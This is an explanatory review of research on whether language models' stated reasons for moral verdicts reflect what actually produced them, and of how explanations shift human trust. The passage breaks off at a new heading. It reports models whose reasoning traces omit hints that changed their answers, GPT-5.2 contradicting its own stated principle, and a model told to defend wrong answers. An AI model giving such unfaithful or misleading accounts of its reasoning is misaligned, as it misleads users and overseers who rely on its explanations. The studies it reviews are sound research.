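# How unfaithful explanations affect trust in AI verdicts on moral and policy questions

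## What is an unfaithful rationale, and do language models give them on moral questions?

Large language models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. People ask them questions that have no established correct answer, such as whether to report a colleague, which of two patients should get the last bed, or whether a city should close its centre to cars. The models nearly always give reasons with their answers. They generate those reasons the same way they generate the answers, word by word, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the reasons *unfaithful* when they do not.

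Experiments on how unfaithful rationales affect people's trust matter only if models actually give such rationales, and they do. Researchers have documented thousands of cases on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The evidence on moral questions is thinner, and much of what looks like evidence shows instead that the models' answers are unstable.

### One verdict, three reasons

A hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. Anna is 34 and came in at ten o'clock. Bernard is 71 and came in at eleven. The doctors think both have the same chance of survival. A nurse types the case into a language model, which answers that Anna should have the ventilator.

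That answer is the *verdict*: what the AI gives as right, permitted or best to do. The *rationale* is the reasons it states for the verdict; many studies call it an explanation or a justification. Suppose now, though nobody on the ward can see it, that age settles the matter for this model. Exchange the two ages, leave everything else as it was, and the verdict goes to Bernard. Under the original verdict the model might have printed any of these:

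- Anna probably has more years of life ahead of her.
- Anna came in first, and between patients with equal need the fairest rule is first come, first served.
- Anna's name comes earlier in the alphabet.

The reason about years of life is *faithful*: it reports the factor that produced the verdict. The reason about the queue is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces a reader, and many readers would prefer it to the one about age. But it is false as an account of this model, because when the ages were swapped, Anna had still arrived first but lost the ventilator. The reason about the alphabet is also false here and would convince nobody, yet if the model had gone by the order of names, it would be the only faithful reason on the list. Plausibility depends on the reader and faithfulness on the model, so a rationale can have either one without the other.

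*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a paper on how language models explain refused requests, defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects how a decision was made. It cites earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues for the claim that models' explanations of their own answers are tuned to be plausible, which makes them somewhat less faithful. This could happen because companies train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and raters can tell whether a reason reads well but not whether it is true of the model.

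*Correctness* is a separate property that belongs to the verdict. Giving Anna the ventilator may be right or wrong whichever of the three reasons accompanies it. A model that openly ranked patients by wealth would be giving a faithful reason for a bad verdict. A reader can check the answer to an arithmetic problem without considering the reasons. The ventilator case has no answer key, since thoughtful people disagree about whether age should count, so the nurse has to rely mostly on the reasons.

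It also matters whether the model gives its reasons before or after its verdict. A *reasoning trace* (researchers often say "chain of thought") is text that a model generates before its answer, and products show it to users in full or as a summary. A *post-hoc rationale* is text that the model generates after the verdict to support it. Only the trace can influence the verdict, though a post-hoc rationale may still accurately report what did.

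*Trust* is the nurse's attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by asking for ratings. *Reliance* is what she does with its advice. She relied on the AI when she leaned towards Bernard, read the answer, and changed to Anna. Trust and reliance can differ, since a tired person may follow a system that she would rate poorly. *Overreliance* means accepting advice that she should have rejected or checked. Researchers can count it for drug doses by comparing what she accepted with the right dose, but it is harder to measure on moral questions such as who gets the ventilator, because somebody first has to say what the right advice was. *Deference* is a narrower kind of reliance, in which the nurse picks Anna because the AI said Anna, and not because she has judged its reasons to be good. If she reads the argument about the queue, finds it sound and acts on it, she relies on the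 AI without deferring to it, even though that argument played no part in producing the verdict.

### Change one thing, then read the reasons

Researchers have no direct view of what produced a verdict, so they test rationales from the outside. The basic test goes like this:

1. Put the case to the model and record the verdict and the rationale.
2. Change one feature of the case and leave the rest alone.
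3. Ask again, and see whether the verdict changes. If it stays the same, the test has nothing to report about that feature.
4. If the verdict changes, look for the feature in the rationale. A rationale that leaves it out has omitted something that made the difference.

In the ventilator case, swapping the patients' ages changes the verdict to Bernard. The rationale fails the test because it is about the queue and doesn't mention age.

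The test can suggest that a feature matters when it doesn't, because models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. A careful tester therefore repeats the question before concluding that the feature changed the verdict. The test can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose the model would choose Anna for her age alone, and would also choose her for her place in the queue alone. Changing only one of these leaves the verdict the same, so the test wrongly indicates that neither counted. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* covers the general case, where several grounds each suffice for a decision and so no single one is necessary.

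*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, is an early demonstration of unfaithful rationales. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompts for hard reasoning tasks, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right answers followed a positional pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers changed with these features, but their reasoning traces never mentioned them.

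In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to newer models trained to produce long traces. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. In Young's summary, the traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

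Young's own measurement, the 2026 successor, is much larger. It covers 12 open-weight models (anyone can download their files) and 498 questions, most of them on school, university and professional subjects. Each model answered each question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and in a third, somebody had got it from the answer key without authorisation. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint.

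When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, with models acknowledging the unauthorised key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and the supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Models were least likely to acknowledge social influences, which are common in conversations about right and wrong.

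The exact percentages deserve little weight. A different classifier, which searched for keywords and sent doubtful cases to a panel of three models, put the rate at 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a looser criterion for acknowledgment. The 25% figure comes from one model on one set of hints, so it should not be quoted as the rate at which language models in general tell the truth about themselves.

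Using a keyword count, Young found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are the part every user sees. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword counts are crude, and a short final answer has less room to mention the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which uses the same kind of professor hint on three small and medium-sized models, argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checks for particular words can mislead. The ventilator example supports this, since a rationale about "years of life ahead" makes the role of age clear without using the word "age". Some of the traces that omit the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false, and the true rate of unfaithfulness is probably lower than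 the omission counts suggest. The objection is weaker when a model's answers break its stated rule after a tester changes a detail that the rule ignores, so that is the kind of evidence to look for on moral questions.

### Verdicts that will not stay put

Much of the recent work on moral answers stops at step 3 of the test. It shows that verdicts change when they should not, but it either doesn't examine the models' stated reasons or examines them for something other than faithfulness.

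In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in several ways that kept the underlying conflict. Trivial edits, such as changing a detail about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the noise, since the models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when asked the identical question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, well above that range.

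Changing the format of the question changed more verdicts in the study than any rewriting of the posts did. On a sample of 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Letting the models reply freely, instead of choosing from a fixed list of verdicts, changed 55.0%. The 55.0% figure is uncertain because a classifier had to assign each free-form reply one of five labels, and two human annotators who tried the same task agreed only 66.1% of the time.

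These results show that the models' verdicts are unstable. Even if a model's verdict depends on whether a story says "I" or "she", its explanation may still accurately report what influenced the verdict each time. Showing that the explanations are unfaithful would require checking whether they mention the point of view, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead measured how confident or hesitant the wording was.

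One of their cases comes close to the full test. A man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with a sentence saying that he did not think he had done anything wrong. Three of the models now blamed him. In the phrases the paper quotes, Claude 3.7 faults him for "overstepping boundaries" and Qwen 2.5 calls him "judgmental and unsupportive". Only his closing sentence had changed, not his conduct towards her. If the full explanations never mentioned that sentence, they were unfaithful. The paper does not count how many other cases are like this one.

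*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against changed the judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When the simulated user stated a view at the start, three of the four models shifted towards it, by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the rating scale, while Claude did not shift significantly. A judging model also flagged more language justifying the user's preferred view in those conversations. This comes closer to unfaithfulness, since a model that can argue either side can give a respectable reason for whichever verdict it reaches. But the team did not check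 whether the replies cited the user's opinion as a reason, and the average shift is small.

### Principles that change while the verdict does not

Some rationales justify the verdict by citing a named moral principle, rule or written policy, such as "a utilitarian would save the five" or "the hospital's triage policy requires it". These *principle-citing rationales* look easier to check than ordinary reasons, because the principle has a meaning independent of the rationale. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested how closely the principle is tied to the verdict.

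Madur, an independent researcher, wrote 100 scenarios, including trolley problems (may you divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five?) and current disputes such as predictive policing. Five models answered each scenario three times in an instant mode and three times in a mode that first generates a reasoning trace. Each reply had to give a yes-or-no judgment and label the ethical framework behind it as utilitarian, deontological (based on duties and rules), virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. Madur compared the majority answers in the two modes and, as a side check, compared each label with the vocabulary of the preceding trace.

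| Model | Verdict changed between modes | Framework label changed between modes | Label matched the wording of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 24% (of 25 usable traces) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 90% (of 264) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 58% (of 91) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 92% (of 298) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 92% (of 296) |

In every model, the label naming the moral principle changed more often than the verdict. This does not prove that the principle played no part in the verdict. There are six labels and only two verdicts, so the label has more ways to change. The label also varied across three repeats of the same question in the same mode, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, against 0 to 7 for the verdict. And a model could honestly reach the same verdict from two different principles. The result does show that a reader who sees "on utilitarian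 grounds" under a verdict might have seen "on grounds of duty" under the same verdict had they asked again.

Only the last column bears on faithfulness, and its evidence is weak. Madur counted stock terms such as "categorical imperative" in each trace. Claude's traces seldom use such terms, so only 25 of 286 were usable, and the interfaces for Claude and GPT-5.5 returned summaries instead of full traces. Madur warns against reading the low figures as evidence of a mismatch, and also advises against trusting a self-applied label without checking it against the reasoning.

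### Reasons that do not fit the choice

A mismatch between the stated reasons and the choice would be better evidence. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They used a scale from developmental psychology, Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment through respect for law to universal ethical principles. They collected over 600 replies from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and had other models assign a stage to each reply.

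Stages 5 and 6, the highest, accounted for 86% of the replies, compared with the paper's reference figure of about 20% for people. The average stage also varied little between problems. It was 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to sound morally mature, regardless of what produces their choices. They also found that some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of a lower stage, which they call moral decoupling.

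This evidence is only suggestive. Across all the models, the reasons and choices were strongly associated, so decoupling is the exception. Kohlberg's stages also grade the reasoning a person gives, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices in the same dilemma, so it is unclear what it means to assign a bare choice to stage 3. Finally, nobody changed an input to see what the choices depended on.

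*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons models give when told to reason before deciding with those they give when told to decide first. In each of its 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two parties. The dilemmas vary the age, sex, social status, fitness and number of the people at risk. A judging model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half about consequences (such as saving the most lives) and half about duties (such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable). The score is the share of consequence reasons minus the share of duty reasons, so it runs from −1 (all duties) to +1 (all consequences).

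Reasons given before the decision averaged +0.05, and reasons given after it +0.23. The paper's summary is that traces favour duty while post-hoc rationales shift towards consequences. By its own averages, the traces are close to an even split and lean towards duty only in comparison with the post-hoc rationales, though they fell clearly on the duty side in the dilemmas about sex (−0.14). The shift is statistically solid, but its meaning is less clear because the decisions changed too. Where one party was larger, models that reasoned first saved 79% of the extra lives at stake, and models that decided first saved 64%. The two sets of reasons therefore explain different sets of decisions, and different decisions may well be made for different reasons.

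The better clue is how closely a model's reasons match its decisions. The types of reason a model gave before deciding correlated strongly with how often it saved the larger group, while those it gave afterwards correlated less strongly. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning traces are more faithful than post-hoc rationales on moral questions. They add that they cannot establish causality, and that caution seems right. The difference matters in practice because people usually ask a chatbot for its reasons after it has answered.

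### A stated rule, and then the genders swapped

The closest thing to a full test on moral questions comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They think planting hints has a limited future as a method, because it depends on models falling for the hints, and better models fall for them less. Their alternative starts from the idea that if a rationale reports a model's real criteria, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

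So they had 18 models answer a question and explain the answer. Five other models, the predictors, then guessed how the same model would answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. That is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a score of 35%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made the model perfectly predictable, and 0% would mean that they didn't help. A negative score would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

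The scores ranged from 11% to 37% across seven datasets, mostly medical and business records. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations an outside model wrote for the same answer. These results are evidence that rationales are not merely decorative. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading.

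In their worked example, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then exchanged the men and the women. The stated principle still implied going straight, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Its rationale was plausible and cited a principle, but its next answer contradicted it. Each model answered each question only once, so the change could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes that explanation less plausible.

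The example does not seem to be an isolated case. The dataset of these dilemmas had the lowest score of the seven, averaging 6.0% across the models, against 42.8% for a dataset on diabetes. The score was negative for all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models, meaning that predictors who read their moral explanations did worse than predictors who read none. It was −30.4% for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

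Low scores on the moral dilemmas have other possible causes. The datasets differ in difficulty and in other ways, and Mayne and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison. A model forced to choose between two nearly equal groups may choose almost at random, and no explanation could make such choices predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness could explain less than half of the shortfall for two models over all seven datasets, but they give no separate estimate for the moral dilemmas. The dilemmas are also all forced choices about who dies in a car crash, so scores on them may be weak evidence about the reasons a model gives when somebody asks whether to report a colleague.

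## Do explanations make people accept AI answers whether or not the answers are right?

On questions with a correct answer, researchers can count how many of the AI's wrong answers people accept, with an explanation and without one.

An explanation that helps people judge an AI's answers should widen the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If someone accepts 60% of both without explanations and 75% of both with them, she has become more agreeable but no better at telling good advice from bad. Many papers conclude that explanations have this effect, but their data mostly show a milder one, in which acceptance of right answers rises a good deal and acceptance of wrong answers rises a little or not at all.

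### Reasons with nothing in them

The suspicion that an explanation works merely by being there is older than AI assistants. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, is the usual reference for the finding that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even if the justification contains no information. For example, someone might ask to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody in the queue.

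In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer had thirty people use a prototype that gave nutrition advice in a laboratory. One group saw the advice alone, one saw it with real explanations, and one saw it with "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information. People reported similar trust with placebic and real explanations. But with roughly ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference, so the two kinds of explanation may still have affected trust differently.

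In two other experiments, poor explanations made people less inclined to trust the AI. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use an image classifier that explained its decisions. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser and showed them an AI's prediction. Some participants also got what the researchers call bogus explanations, which are plausible but hardly faithful. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who got no explanation, and participants in general leaned towards their own intuitions. Perhaps people accept an empty explanation when they don't look at it closely, and they look more closely when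 the subject is songs or pictures because they already have opinions about those. That would fit all three results, but none of the experiments tested it.

### Ninety studies of trust

Eiband and colleagues, like much of the literature, measured trust rather than reliance. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variance in trust (0.2 squared). The paper describes the correlation as moderate in its abstract and weak in its results section, and it is weak by the cut-offs the paper quotes.

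The studies behind the average also disagree. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between their results is real and not due to chance, so explanations probably raise trust a great deal in some settings and not at all in others. Most of the systems were types that predate chatbots, such as decision trees and image classifiers with charts attached.

Trust ratings also do not distinguish trust in right answers from trust in wrong ones, and a better meta-analysis would not fix this. If explanations exposed a system's mistakes, people might well trust that system less, even though the explanations had worked as they should. Atf and Lewis acknowledge this when they quote other researchers' remark that interpretable models may produce distrust, because they let people decide whether trust is deserved.

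### An adviser no better than the reader

By 2020 a number of experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone reached 87.0%, so people would have done better by always accepting its answers. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, whether or not it gives them a good reason to agree.

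Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 recruits judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. The researchers paid extra for correct answers.

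On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's confidence figure scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its recommendation scored 88%. Explanations made no reliable difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommendation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

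The book reviews were an exception. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed a few obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In the book group, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of the group answering logic questions. Explanations seem to do the most harm when readers cannot tell on their own that the answer is wrong.

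The researchers also wrote some explanations themselves. More people called these useful than the automatic ones (53% against 38% on the beer reviews), but accuracy did not improve significantly. Every group saw the confidence figure, so the experiment measures only what explanations add to that figure, not what they add to an answer alone.

### Hard questions and a chatbot called Theta

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with fluent paragraphs written by a language model instead of highlighted words. They told 308 people that an AI named Theta would help them with factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had actually prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each person answered eight questions,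 and Theta was wrong on four. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so participants often already believed the wrong answer.

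Kim and colleagues found, as Bansal and colleagues did, that adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was 11 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, but the difference between the two was not significant, and agreement with wrong answers was already high, which left less room for it to rise. We therefore can't conclude from this table that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, or that they raised agreement equally for both.

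People's ratings of the explanations distinguished right AI answers from wrong ones even less than their own answers did. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the quality of Theta's justification at 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. About two thirds of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, compared with 28% after an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

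Links worked better than explanations at keeping people from wrong answers. They lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. Some of this came from people who opened the links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not click. Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which ordinary chatbot users cannot take for granted. When Kim and colleagues added an explanation to the links, agreement with wrong answers rose back to 76.9%.

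Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes it about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. For wrong answers with no explanation, the figure works out at about 73%. Readers therefore notice contradictions to some degree, but they still accepted most of the answers that were undermined by their own explanations. There were only three such questions, and they may have differed from the others in ways besides consistency. The explanations also date from the summer of 2024, and if newer models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, readers will have one less sign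 of an error.

### Reasons from an AI that lacks a fact

Participants in these experiments often had little information of their own to weigh against the AI's reasons. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave people information that the AI lacked. Their 752 participants played hiring managers, and each CV consisted of ratings from 1 to 5. For the first 20 candidates, people saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decision. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating, and the researchers told everyone so. Unlike the explanations that Maes and co-authors (2025) tested, its reasoning was not deceptive, but it left out the most important rating.

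Each person decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every correct decision. One group saw a spinning icon and the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The others watched a version of the model's reasoning appear word by word, with either one line of argument or three.

For the candidates with a personality rating, people's final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw the brief version, and 81.7% when they saw the long one. The gain of about four points is modest, but it appeared in people who had already committed to an answer and knew that the AI was missing a key fact. The length of the reasoning made no difference, which is a little surprising because research on persuasion had generally found that more elaborate arguments persuade better.

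Chen and colleagues argue that the reasoning led people to use less of what they knew. Learning the personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 points in the group with brief reasoning and 15.0 points in the group with long reasoning. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because part of the smaller gain comes from a higher starting point. Each gain is accuracy on the second 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20, and Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 by leading them to agree with the AI, which was a better judge than they were on those candidates.

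### Eight exam problems, four wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the experiment closest to what people see in a chatbot today, though it is also one of the smallest. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compares reasoning traces, summaries of traces, post-hoc explanations and no explanation. The researchers used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high-school graduates online. They wanted participants who could follow a worked solution but couldn't produce one, so that they would have to rely on the explanation.

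Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For each problem, participants said whether they thought the AI's answer was correct, and earned 25 cents if they judged it properly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with the full reasoning trace;
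- the answer with a short summary of the trace, which is close to what most commercial chatbots display;
- the answer with a post-hoc explanation of why it was correct;
- the answer with a post-hoc text that gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of post-hoc text. It was given the problem and R1's answer but not R1's trace, so it could not report how R1 had reached that answer. For the one-sided explanation, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

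Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of the accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The reported percentages for the group without explanations correspond to accepting 58 of 96 right answers and 52 of 96 wrong ones. (That is 24 people's worth of answers, one fewer than the paper's 25.) The group's false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, is 52 ÷ 110, or 47.3%. The group with one-sided explanations accepted 74 of 100 right answers and 58 of 100 wrong ones, so its false trust is 58 ÷ 132, or 43.9%.

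People who read one-sided explanations accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, yet they scored lower on false trust because they accepted so many more of the right ones. False trust is the share of accepted answers that turn out to be wrong. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is a poor measure of whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers. For that, one needs the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which the paper calls misjudgment.

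| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

(A second table in the paper puts the acceptance of right answers up to a point higher in some conditions.)

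False trust was highest when participants saw only the answer. Yet the paper's introduction states that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. A footnote acknowledges the opposite and attributes it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That is a weak explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, so the other groups should have known just as little.

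Compared with the answer alone, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong answers (54.0% against 54.2%). This contradicts the abstract's claim that traces and post-hoc explanations increase acceptance of the model's answers "regardless of their correctness". With summaries of traces, people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both, by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found increases of 11 and 4.6 points with quite different questions, so the two experiments agree rather well on the effect of an ordinary explanation.

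The sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion. With about 100 wrong answers in each condition, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way for the difference between two conditions. The true effect of one-sided explanations on the acceptance of wrong answers could therefore be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. Even the 14-point rise for right answers barely exceeds this rough margin. The real margin is probably wider, because each person judged four wrong answers and some people are more trusting than others.

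The paper's statistical models don't settle this question because they compare every other condition only with the two-sided explanation, so they never test the one-sided explanation, the trace or the summary against no explanation. The models give some support to the two-sided explanation. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one, and people given no explanation judged fewer answers correctly than people given the two-sided one (53.1% against 60.4%). But the two-sided explanation did not significantly reduce the acceptance of wrong answers compared with no explanation, and a simpler calculation of its 11-point advantage over the one-sided explanation is consistent with no difference.

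Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. By their own figures, the full reasoning trace did equally well. Readers of the trace judged 60.5% of the answers correctly, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points for the trace and 20.8 for the two-sided text. Readers of the two-sided text were more cautious, accepting fewer answers, both right and wrong, than readers of the trace. Caution is more useful when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose, but this doesn't settle whether two-sided explanations are a good remedy in general.

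Accuracy was low throughout this experiment, at about 60% in the best conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations slightly helped people who said they could not solve the problem. Their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with reasons for and against, and 58.9% with the trace.

Testing explanations with an AI that is wrong half the time also makes them look worse than they would with a more accurate AI. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right on 90 problems out of 100, people without explanations would accept about 5 wrong answers and reject 36 right ones. With one-sided explanations, they would accept about 6 wrong answers and reject 23 right ones, a clear improvement overall. The rates would probably change, since people who found the AI reliable might start to accept nearly everything. But the example shows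 why a hospital or school cannot use an experiment with an AI that is right only half the time to decide whether to switch explanations off.

### Which text seemed to reveal the AI's reasoning?

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided explanation, 72.4% for the two-sided text, 64.0% for the summary of the reasoning trace, and 56.5% for the trace itself. They therefore found the trace, which R1 generated on its way to the answer, less helpful than an explanation by another model that had no access to the trace and was instructed to defend the answer whatever it was.

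People who found an explanation helpful tended to accept the answer. When they called the explanation helpful, they judged the AI correct 86.7% of the time, although it was correct only half the time. When they called it unhelpful, they judged the AI correct 35.6% of the time. Participants were asked about helpfulness after they had judged the answer, so some may have first decided that the answer was right and then thought well of the explanation because of it.

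Kim and colleagues found the same belief in interviews before their main experiment. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they thought of its explanations. Nine thought the explanations at least partly described how ChatGPT had reached its answer. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, rejected this outright. One of them said that ChatGPT was trained "to provide answers that look like an explanation".

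## Can readers tell an unfaithful explanation from a faithful one?

People who believe that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer may not be harmed if they notice when it doesn't. Nobody has properly tested whether they do. Explanations can be bad in several ways, and experiments on whether readers notice bad ones have mostly varied something other than faithfulness.

### False, flawed or unfaithful

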